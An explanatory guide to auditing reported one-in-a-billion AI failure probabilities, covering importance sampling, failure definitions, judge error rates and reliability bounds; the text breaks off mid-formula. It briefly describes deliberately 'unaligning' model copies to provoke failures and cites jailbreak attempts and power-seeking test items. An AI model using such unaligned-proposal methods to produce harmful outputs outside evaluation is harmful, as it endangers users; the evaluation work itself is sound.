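# When to believe a reported one-in-a-billion AI failure probability

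## What a one-in-a-billion failure estimate is and how one is produced

An AI model's failure probability is the chance that one run ends in something its developers or users want to avoid, such as usable instructions for a weapon or a deleted database. The ordinary way to measure it is to run the model many times and count the failures. Some evaluations now report probabilities as small as one in a billion (10⁻⁹), which are too small to measure by counting for a model of useful size. These figures come from statistical estimators, chiefly importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and then corrects for having done so. A few thousand runs are enough when the correction works well, but when it works badly the estimator can still return a precise-looking number that is wrong by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An auditor therefore needs to know how the evaluator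 produced such a figure before accepting or rejecting it.

Numbers this small matter because people use the big AI services so often. If one use has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure, it has a 1 − 10⁻⁹ chance of going well. For n independent uses, the chance that all of them go well is that number multiplied by itself n times, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ

With n at one billion this comes to almost exactly 1 − 1/e, where e is the constant 2.718…, or about 63%.

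A billion uses with a one-in-a-billion failure probability produce one failure on average, but a failure is not certain. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million failure probability and approximate the formula above by n times the probability, which gives 1. This approximation is accurate only when the product is small. Here the product is the average number of failures per day, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%, because some days have two or three failures and 37% have none. The average is the same whether or not the uses are independent, but the 63% figure requires independence. If failures cluster, the average stays the same and more days pass without any.

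A billion uses is less than a day's traffic for the largest service. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If every message were an independent use with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure, an average day would bring 2.5 failures, and about 92% of days would bring at least one. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion active users, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). At the old rate of messages per person, that would mean more than 4 billion messages a day, though the two user counts may not measure the same thing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026)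 points out that a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times if a billion people continuously run agents, which are AI systems that run code, manage files and call other services without a person approving each step.

### The terms

The tested model is the AI model whose failure probability the evaluator wants to know, with its decoding settings fixed. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The decoding settings control that draw; temperature, for example, affects how often the model picks a less likely token. The definition includes these settings because changing the temperature changes every probability.

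The failure event is the precisely defined set of outputs that count as failures, or of whole episodes if the tested model is an agent. A judge, which can be a classifier, a program or a person, decides whether a given output belongs to that set. Angell and colleagues, for example, use a language model that scores answers from 0 to 1, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more.

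In symbols, let p(y) be the probability that the tested model produces the output y in response to a given prompt. Let f(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability, μ, is then the total probability of all the failing outputs:

μ = Σ p(y) f(y)

where Σ means adding up over every possible y. Nobody can carry out that sum. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 and tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens. So evaluators estimate μ from a sample.

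An estimator is a procedure for turning a random sample into a guess at the true value. A fresh sample will give a different guess. The bias is the difference between the true value and the average guess over endless repetitions with fresh samples. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the guess and gives a typical size for the random part of the error.

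The size of an error in a very small probability means little unless it is compared with the probability itself. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the true value. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the difference is only 0.000000009, but the relative error is 9, or 900%. A service that expected one failure a day based on that estimate would average one every ten days. If the estimate were instead ten times too low, the service would average ten failures a day. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the true value.

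### Direct sampling

The simplest estimator is to run the tested model N times, count the failures and divide by N. This is direct sampling, which the technical literature calls naive Monte Carlo. Its standard error is √(μ(1 − μ)/N), and for small μ the relative standard error is close to

1 / √(Nμ)

The estimate's precision depends only on Nμ, the expected number of failures. A hundred expected failures give a relative standard error of 10%. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, that takes 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) runs, the figure Yang and colleagues also give. Reducing the error to 1% takes 10¹³ runs.

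An evaluator with a budget of 10,000 runs will, in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, see no failures at all and report zero.

### Importance sampling

The way round this is to sample from something that fails more often. Call it the proposal, and let q(y) be the probability that it produces y. The proposal's own failure rate is of no interest, since it is a different model from the one people will use. But there is an exact way to get from the proposal's outputs back to the tested model's failure probability. Start from the definition:

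μ = Σ p(y) f(y)

Multiply and divide each term by q(y), which leaves its value unchanged:

μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × f(y)

The fraction in brackets is the importance weight, w(y): how probable the output is under the tested model, divided by how probable it is under the proposal. With that name the line becomes

μ = Σ q(y) × w(y) f(y)

Now each value w(y) f(y) is multiplied by the probability that the proposal produces it, and all the products are added up. That is just what an average is. So

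μ = the average of w(y) f(y) over outputs drawn from the proposal

Up to here everything is exact. The estimate comes from replacing the full average with the average over N actual draws, y₁ to y_N:

estimate = (1/N) × [w(y₁) f(y₁) + … + w(y_N) f(y_N)]

Each failure contributes its weight, which is small if the proposal made that output much more likely than it really is. Outputs that do not fail contribute zero.

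The derivation divides by q(y), so q(y) must be above zero for every failing output that the tested model could produce. Yang and colleagues state the condition in that form. Angell and colleagues require q(y) to be above zero for every output the tested model could produce, failing or not. That is safe but stricter than necessary, because harmless outputs add nothing to the sum. If the proposal can never produce some of the tested model's failures, the estimate will on average be too low by exactly the tested model's total probability of producing those failures.

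To compute a weight, the evaluator takes an output sampled from the proposal and finds the probability of each token under each model. The probability of the whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is the product of the token-by-token ratios. The evaluator therefore needs the token probabilities from both models, under the same decoding settings as the runs, as well as the text of the outputs.

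A tiny example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the only failing output is one particular string of three tokens, and that the tested model picks each of them, when its turn comes, with probability 1 in 1,000. The whole string then has probability 10⁻⁹. Suppose the proposal picks each of the three with probability of about 79.4%, so that it writes the whole string half the time. The weight of the failing output is

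10⁻⁹ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁹

The token ratios lead to the same place: 0.001 divided by 0.794 is about 0.00126, and the cube of that is 2 × 10⁻⁹.

If we draw 10,000 outputs from the proposal, about 5,000 will be failures, each contributing 2 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 10⁻⁵. Dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹, which matches the true probability.

Each draw contributes either zero or 2 × 10⁻⁹, with equal probability, so it is always 10⁻⁹ away from the true value. Averaging 10,000 independent draws divides the typical error by √10,000, or 100. This gives a standard error of 10⁻¹¹, which is 1% of the true value. If 5,070 of the draws were failures, the estimate would be 1.014 × 10⁻⁹. Direct sampling would need ten trillion draws for the same precision, a billion times as many.

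The example is easy because there is only one way to fail. Every failure therefore has the same weight, and the evaluator could not have missed that way of failing.

### What "unbiased" promises

Importance sampling is unbiased for every proposal that meets the condition above, including very bad ones. Reports of small probabilities often mention this property. It means that if the evaluator repeated the whole procedure endlessly and averaged the results, the average would be the true probability, but any single result could still be far from it.

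Direct sampling is also unbiased, which shows how little unbiasedness can guarantee about a single estimate. Suppose again that the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and each estimate uses 10,000 runs. Nearly every estimate is zero. About once in 100,000 repetitions, a failure occurs and the estimate is 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times too high. The average over all repetitions is 10⁻⁹, but no single estimate is close to it.

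An importance sampling estimate cannot be negative, so if it is unbiased, its chance of overstating the true probability by a factor of c or more is at most 1 in c (Markov's inequality). For example, if more than 1% of runs came out at 100 times the truth or higher, those runs alone would pull the average above the truth, and the estimator would be biased. There is no similar limit on understatement. An unbiased estimator can come out a thousand times too low in almost every run, as long as the rare remaining runs are high enough to restore the average. This matters for safety because an auditor sees only one run or a handful, and these may all be far too low.

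When direct sampling produces zero failures in 10,000 runs, the evaluator can see that there is too little data. Importance sampling can hide this shortage. If the tested model can fail in two ways and the proposal almost never draws the second, the evaluator will still see thousands of failures with nearly equal weights and get a positive estimate, but that estimate will cover only the first way. The true variance is as unknown as μ, so in practice evaluators calculate the standard error from the same draws. The error bar therefore omits the second way too.

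Angell and colleagues note that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of draws increases, but convergence alone doesn't establish whether 10,000 draws are enough.

### The ideal proposal

Since any permitted proposal gets the average right, the difference between a good one and a bad one lies in the variance. Yang and colleagues split it into two parts:

variance of the estimate = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

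r is the share of the proposal's outputs that fail. D measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different failures. Each failing output has a ratio, which is its share of all failures under the tested model divided by its share under the proposal. D is the average squared difference between this ratio and 1, taken over failures drawn from the proposal. If every failing output has become more likely by the same factor, every ratio is 1 and D is zero. If the proposal has amplified some failures less than others, D is larger, and it has no upper limit.

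In the three-token example, r is one half and D is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the relative standard error is 1/√10,000, the same 1% as before. If the proposal failed only once in a hundred draws, with D still zero, the bracket would be 99 and the relative standard error about 10%, which is still excellent for a one-in-a-billion event. So a proposal doesn't need to fail very often. The danger is a large D, which depends on what the literature calls coverage, or how well the proposal reaches every kind of failure in proportion to its probability under the tested model.

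The formula also shows what a perfect proposal would look like. It would fail every time, making r equal to 1, and it would keep all failures in their original proportions, making D zero. There is exactly one such distribution, the tested model conditioned on failure. Discard every output that does not fail, then scale up the rest until their probabilities add to 1:

q*(y) = p(y) f(y) / μ

Sampling each failing output y with probability p(y)/μ instead of p(y) makes it a billion times more likely when μ is 10⁻⁹. The weight of any draw is p(y) divided by p(y)/μ, which is μ, the failure probability being estimated. A single draw would therefore be enough, and repeated estimates would never vary.

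To compute a weight, the evaluator needs q*(y), but the formula for q*(y) contains μ, the number the evaluator is trying to find. Sampling from q* is no easier. The evaluator could run the tested model and keep only the failures, but that yields about one output per billion runs, and by the time there were enough to be useful, the evaluator could have estimated μ directly by counting them. The evaluator could instead try to write the failing text token by token, but this requires knowing at every point how likely the text so far is to end in failure, which means summing over all possible continuations. Yang and colleagues point out that, before the first token, this likelihood is μ itself.

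### Altered models as proposals

Every proposal used in practice is therefore an approximation to q*, and most of the skill in importance sampling goes into building it. In finance and manufacturing, where the technique has a long history, analysts can often derive a good proposal from the mathematical structure of the problem. Language models have little such structure. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so a proposal has to shift a very large number of distributions in a coordinated way.

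An early attempt avoided the difficulty by sampling inputs. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, estimated how often random inputs would lead small models to choose a particular next token. The models always chose their most probable token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that, in tests on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, importance sampling with proposal distributions over inputs did better than the methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity.

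In 2026 researchers turned to the randomness in the outputs, and used as proposals copies of the tested model that had been altered to make failure more likely. An altered copy is itself a language model, so it writes whole outputs and gives an exact probability for each, from which the weights can be computed directly. It also starts out as the tested model, which gives some hope that it will fail in the same ways, although nothing guarantees this after the alteration. Angell and colleagues used this approach for harmful answers with probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and Yang and colleagues, with a method they call Iterative Unalignment, used it for artificial test events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Both groups hold the prompt fixed, so their probabilities are shares of the outputs that one prompt can produce, whereas a 10⁻⁹ in ARC's experiments is a share of random inputs.

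## Establish which event, unit and inputs the figure refers to

A figure of 10⁻⁹ has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies the failure event, the unit that the probability applies to (a token, a response, a conversation, an agent run or a day), the source of the inputs, the decoding settings and the judge. Changing any of these can shift the figure by orders of magnitude, even without retraining the model.

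### The event and the unit

A report might give a one-in-a-billion chance that a model explains how to make a poisonous gas. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures events like this in three ways: the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, the probability of a revealing keyword, such as an ingredient, within that sentence, and the share of freely sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. The first takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. Counting answers that contain the keyword can overstate the probability, because the count includes safety warnings that name the ingredient.

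When a score defines the event, the cutoff matters just as much. Yang and colleagues scored ten-token outputs of GPT-2 Small with a profanity classifier that runs from 0 to 1. About 5% of outputs scored above 0.5, but only 0.0086% scored above 0.999. A careless writer could call both events "profane output", though the second is about 580 times rarer.

The probability also depends on the unit it covers, such as the number of tokens generated. In the same experiments, the odd token "RandomRedditor" had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of appearing at least once in ten generated tokens, 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ in thirty and 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ in fifty. Multiplying the ten-token figure by five would have given 7.1 × 10⁻⁹, about 30% too high, because the token was less likely to appear for the first time later in the text.

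If a whole has k parts that each fail with probability p, the whole fails with a probability between p and k × p, however the parts depend on one another. If the parts are independent and k × p is small, the probability is close to k × p. The rule doesn't hold when later parts are riskier than earlier ones, as may happen when an agent gains permissions during its work. An agent run has no standard length, so a figure "per run" needs a stated limit on steps or time.

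The table converts "one in a billion" into average failures for a service that sends 2.5 billion responses a day, about ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025. It uses illustrative round numbers of 500 tokens per response and ten responses per conversation.

| Unit with a 10⁻⁹ failure probability | Average failures across the service |
|---|---|
| Token | 1,250 a day |
| Response | 2.5 a day |
| Conversation | One every four days |
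| Day of the whole service | One every 2.7 million years |

### The decoding settings

The failing string of three tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a probability of 10⁻⁹ at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the decoder squares each token's probability and then rescales. If a single alternative token has the other 99.9% at each step, each failing token drops to about one in a million and the whole string to about 10⁻¹⁸. At temperature 0, the decoder always picks the most probable token, so the string never appears. Some services also bar the least likely tokens at each step, which makes many rare outputs impossible.

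Angell and colleagues compared two settings on 313 harmful requests from a test set called StrongREJECT. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. At temperature 1, with 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Part of the rise comes from the extra attempts, but these only matter when decoding is random, because at temperature 0 the model would repeat the same answer. A test that finds no harmful answers at temperature 0 therefore can't support a claim about a service that runs at temperature 1.

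### Randomness in the inputs and in the outputs

Write μ(x) for the failure probability when the prompt is x, and D(x) for the probability that x is the prompt that arrives. The average failure probability over all prompts is

average = Σ D(x) μ(x)

Angell's and Yang's groups estimate μ(x) for individual inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the paper behind ARC's results, estimates the whole sum at temperature 0. At that temperature each μ(x) is either 0 or 1, so the sum is the share of inputs that fail.

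The two kinds of figure have different consequences for an attacker. If one fixed prompt fails in 10⁻⁹ of its outputs, an attacker must send it about a billion times on average to cause a failure. If 10⁻⁹ of inputs fail at temperature 0, an attacker who finds one of them can cause the failure every time.

A deployed service usually has both kinds of randomness. Jones and colleagues combine them by taking one random output from each of n prompts, x₁ to xₙ:

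P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − μ(x₁)) × … × (1 − μ(xₙ))

They found that this probability could be high even when no single prompt had a high failure probability. They also note that the few prompts with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk, and that an evaluator who tests a modest set of prompts is likely to miss them.

Suppose that almost all prompts fail with probability 10⁻¹², but one prompt in a million fails with probability 10⁻². The average is

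(0.999999 × 10⁻¹²) + (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) ≈ 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁸

Rare prompts with a much higher chance of failure account for 99.99% of the average failure probability, which is 10⁻⁸. The median prompt's failure probability is only 10⁻¹², and the geometric mean, which people often use for numbers that span many orders of magnitude, is almost the same. A report could therefore truthfully say that a typical prompt fails about once in a trillion outputs. At 2.5 billion responses a day, a reader would then expect one failure every 400 days, but the service would average 25 a day.

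Measuring each prompt more accurately doesn't fix this. If the evaluator picks 1,000 prompts at random and measures every one perfectly, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample contains none of the dangerous prompts, in which case the average comes out at 10⁻¹². The dangerous prompts may also look ordinary, since Angell's group found that rewording a question can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. To interpret an average, readers therefore need to know where the prompts came from and how many the evaluator tried. If the figure is for a single prompt, they need the prompt itself, including any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model for one application).

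### The judge

For events more complicated than a single token, the judge's procedure often serves as the definition. ARC offers the example of "writes buggy code", which an evaluator could define as GPT-4 ending its response with YES when asked whether the code contains any bugs. The estimator then measures the probability of that YES. More generally, it measures the probability that the judge flags an output:

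P(flag) = μ × (1 − m) + (1 − μ) × a

Here μ is the true failure probability, m is the share of failures the judge misses, and a is the share of harmless outputs it flags (the false-positive rate).

A judge that misses a random fifth of all failures makes the estimate 20% too low, which hardly matters at this scale. Missing a whole kind of failure is much worse. Suppose the tested model gives dangerous instructions openly with probability 10⁻⁹ and inside a story with probability 10⁻⁶. If the judge catches every open case, misses every story case and has no false positives, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, about a thousand times too low. The estimate would still be 10⁻⁹ if the probability of the story version rose to one in a hundred, and more samples would only narrow the error bar.

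Real judges have such weak spots. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test built around human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, by as much as twenty to one for the model Fanar. Simple programs can do even worse. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a detector that searched for fixed phrases. It labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

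An evaluator's false positives limit how low a failure probability it can report. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and the false-positive rate is 10⁻⁴, a billion direct runs would produce about 100,000 false flags and one real failure, and the evaluator would report about 10⁻⁴. Improving the tested model would not lower that figure. Subtracting the false-positive rate would work only if the evaluator knew it to within about 10⁻⁹, or one part in 100,000, which would take about 10¹⁴ harmless outputs with reliable labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses an easier version of the problem, testing whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a set limit when the judge is imperfect. That can work when the limit is large compared with the uncertainty about the judge's errors, but a limit of 10⁻⁹ is too small.

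Importance sampling doesn't remove the floor set by false positives, but it can hide it. Suppose the proposal distribution produces a real failure half the time and otherwise behaves like the tested model. Each harmless output is then half as likely as under the tested model, so its importance weight is 2. In 10,000 draws there are about 5,000 harmless outputs, and a single false positive among them adds 2/10,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, to the estimate, which is 200,000 times the true probability of 10⁻⁹. If the false-positive rate is 10⁻⁴, about 61% of evaluations contain no false positives and give an estimate of 10⁻⁹, while the other 39% give 2 × 10⁻⁴ or more.

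The proportion of flags that are correct is a poor guide to whether the estimate is reliable. With 5,000 correct flags and one wrong one, 99.98% are correct and the estimate is still useless. People need to read the flagged outputs, starting with those that contribute most to the total. This is feasible for a few thousand flags, and it removes the false positives that occurred. To find failures the judge missed, someone also has to read outputs it passed.

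The false-positive rates in recent safety tests are far above 10⁻⁹. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge models on conversations between people and AI companions. On the harmless conversations, the false-positive rate was 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6, 26% for GPT-5.4 and 90% for Mistral Medium 3. The lowest rate, from a small Qwen3 model, was 3%, or 30 million times 10⁻⁹. In *SARSteer* (2025), human annotators checked a judge's verdicts on 500 outputs. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe outputs and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones.

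These rates don't transfer directly to other prompts. A judge may make far fewer mistakes on a prompt that nearly always draws the same short refusal, but the evaluator has to show that. High agreement with human labels isn't enough to show it. The Claude judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 with human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is a good score for measuring common failures, but a judge with that score could still have a false-positive rate millions of times too high for measuring rare ones.

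*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited StrongREJECT, the judge that Angell's group used for harmful requests. People labelled 6,642 outputs that the judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. The outputs came from deliberate attempts to get past four models' safeguards, so the share could be quite different for ordinary requests. The miss rate is unknown because the labels don't cover unflagged outputs. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset, though this was a hard test because StrongREJECT had misjudged every harmless item in it. Still, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so a panel of judges is not a dependable fix.

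### Failures that arrive together

Even a correct average failure probability doesn't determine how the failures will be spread over time. A service with 100 million responses a day and an average failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per response would average 0.1 failures a day. If the failures are independent, they will occur one at a time, about ten days apart on average.

Now suppose that the failures have a shared cause. On one day in a thousand, a faulty update raises the failure probability of every response to 10⁻⁶, and on all other days it is zero. The average is still 10⁻⁹ and the service still expects 0.1 failures a day, but the failures come in batches of about 100, nearly three years apart. An evaluator who tests the model on an ordinary day finds no failures.

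The variance shows the difference. If p is the day's failure probability, which itself varies from day to day, and n is the number of responses, then for small p

variance of the daily count ≈ n × average(p) + n² × variance(p)

If failures are independent and their probability is constant, only the first term remains, and it equals 0.1. The faulty updates add a second term of about 10, which raises the standard deviation from 0.32 to 3.2. Because that term grows with the square of n, shared causes matter most for the largest services.

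System prompts are one likely source of clustered failures, since every conversation in an application can share the same one. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts to study how the choice of prompt affects behavior such as picking power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions. They did not measure clustering in real traffic, but a developer who deploys a bad system prompt exposes all of the application's users to it at once. User prompts can also become popular online. If 100,000 people send one of the prompts with a 10⁻² failure probability on the same day, about 1,000 failures will occur that day.

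An auditor can ask the evaluator to put the whole claim into one sentence, with every bracket filled in:

> This estimate applies to [tested model and version], running with [decoding settings] on inputs from [one stated prompt, or a described source of user and system prompts]. The average probability that one [token, response, conversation, agent run of stated length, or day of stated traffic] contains [failure event] is [estimate]. [Judge] identifies failures using [cutoff], with [measured rates of misses and false positives on similar outputs]. Failures may occur together because of [shared causes].

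## Work out what direct testing could have shown

After stating the claim in one sentence, the auditor can calculate what the evaluator would have learned by running the tested model and counting failures. Direct sampling uses no proposal distribution or importance weights, so this baseline doesn't depend on the estimator being right.

### The rule of three

Suppose the tested model runs n times without a failure. If its failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

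(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Take natural logarithms of both sides. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Ten thousand runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ requires three billion. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

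The 95% means that a model with a failure probability above the bound would pass a test of that length less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption about which failure probabilities were likely before the test.

A bound is also less informative than an estimate, because three billion runs without a failure are consistent with a true probability of either 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁵. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 10% takes the 10¹¹ runs calculated earlier, and about a third of such experiments would still miss by more than 10%. Getting within 10% of the true value in 95% of experiments takes nearly 4 × 10¹¹ runs.

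The cost of three billion runs depends on how long each run is. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, three billion responses of 500 tokens would cost $1.5 million, and 100 billion would cost $50 million. Three billion agent runs of a million tokens each would cost $3 billion. A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day would reach three billion in about 29 hours, but any failures would already have reached users, and a judge would still have to check every response.

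### Exact intervals for small counts

If the runs produce only a few failures, the usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate breaks down. With no failures the estimated standard error is zero, and with one failure the interval extends below zero. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids both problems. For k observed failures, its upper limit is the p at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the p at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. When failures are rare and n is large, the limits are simple multiples of 1/n:

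| Failures in n runs | 95% interval for the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7/n |
| 1 | 0.025/n to 5.6/n |
| 3 | 0.62/n to 8.8/n |
| 10 | 4.8/n to 18.4/n |
| 100 | 81/n to 122/n |

The first row has 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

The second row shows how an auditor can refute a figure with relatively little testing. One failure in 10,000 direct runs puts the lower limit on the failure probability at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2,500 times a reported 10⁻⁹. Someone has to read the output before counting it as a failure, since a judge's false positive would look the same. Ten thousand runs without a failure would provide almost no evidence for the reported figure.

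### When clean runs count for less

The n in these formulas counts independent trials drawn from the inputs that the claim describes. A test that runs each of 1,000 prompts a million times has a billion runs but samples only 1,000 prompts. If no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that nearly always fail is 3/1,000. At temperature 0, repeated runs of the same prompt add no information.

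Trials can also depend on one another in time, for example when they share a server fault or a conversation history. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this, in which a failure follows a failure with probability λ. When p is small, the rule of three becomes approximately

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − λ))

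When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the evaluator needs ten times as many trials. When λ is 1, every trial has the same result as the first, so a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

An imperfect judge weakens the bound in a similar way. If it misses a random share m of failures, n tests with no flags give a bound of 3/(n(1 − m)).

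The bounds also assume that the evaluator fixed n in advance. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁹, and the evaluator plans three billion runs to show that it is lower. The test has a 5% chance of wrongly succeeding. If one run fails, the evaluator might add 1.74 billion more and see no further failures. The exact one-sided 95% bound for one failure in 4.74 billion runs is again 10⁻⁹. Allowing this extension raises the chance of wrongly succeeding to 7.6%, and allowing a second raises it to 9.4%. Starting again from zero is worse, because an evaluator who can run up to 20 separate tests and report only one without failures has a 64% chance of getting such a test. The auditor should therefore ask for the stopping rule and for every run, including those from abandoned tests.

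### The argument that testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI evaluators did, because they work to requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

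A popular shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record lets us predict. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

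P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. The observer can expect the clean record to last as long again with even odds, and an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours takes 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing. Applied to runs instead of hours, 10,000 clean runs give even odds of a failure somewhere in the next 10,000.

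A fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so a repaired system needs a further period without failures before we can trust it again. Retraining a language model after a failure produces a different model from the one tested, so the earlier failure-free runs no longer count in full.

Butler and Finelli conceded an exception to this argument for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing. Many language model evaluations are closer to this exception than to a flight controller, since an evaluator can send thousands of prompts in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their own paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit and say that the limit depends on the system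 and on how much testing someone can pay for. They expect that, as computing gets cheaper, doubts about the test setup and the judge will matter more than the number of runs. The argument therefore shows that a few thousand runs are far too few to establish 10⁻⁹, but not that 10⁻⁹ is unreachable for a chatbot's short responses. It applies almost unchanged to long agent runs.

### What prior evidence can add

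Bayesians reply that an assessor always knows something before testing begins. Evidence about the design or about similar systems gives the assessor a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. Runs without a failure then update the prior. A favourable prior can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but the result is only as reliable as the prior, and few people can honestly state a complete one.

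In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is below some value y, rather than a full prior. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out how unforgiving this is before any testing. Let d be the doubt, here 1%. In the worst case the system has failure probability y if the assessor is right and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The probability that the next run fails is then

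y(1 − d) + d = y + d − yd

An assessor relying on judgement alone can't claim a failure probability smaller than d, their doubt about that judgement. To claim 10⁻⁹, they must therefore have less than one part in a billion of doubt.

Clean runs help quickly because they rule out the possibility that the system fails every time. If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 0.0005, the worst-case probability of failure on the next run starts at 0.0105 and drops to 0.00057 after 50 clean runs. It never goes below 0.0005 unless the assessor also believes that the system might be perfect. After a large number n of clean runs, the worst-case probability is close to y + d/(2.7n), where y is the claimed failure probability and d is the assessor's doubt that the claim holds. If y is 10⁻⁹ and d is 1%, about 3.7 million clean runs, far fewer than three billion, reduce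 the worst-case probability to 2 × 10⁻⁹.

One possible source of 99% confidence in 10⁻⁹ is the developer's record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. To reach 99%, a developer would need to know that 98 earlier models had all met the 10⁻⁹ target.

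The calculation is different when the assessor wants confidence in an upper bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers this case for self-driving cars. The upper bound is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile, and the engineering goal is a hundred times lower. By the rule of three, it takes 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the cars meet the engineering goal needs 69 million, while one who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

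Those last two numbers follow from a short formula. Write confidence as odds, so that 90% is 9 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. In the worst case, n clean trials change the odds by

odds after = odds before × e^(n(b − g))

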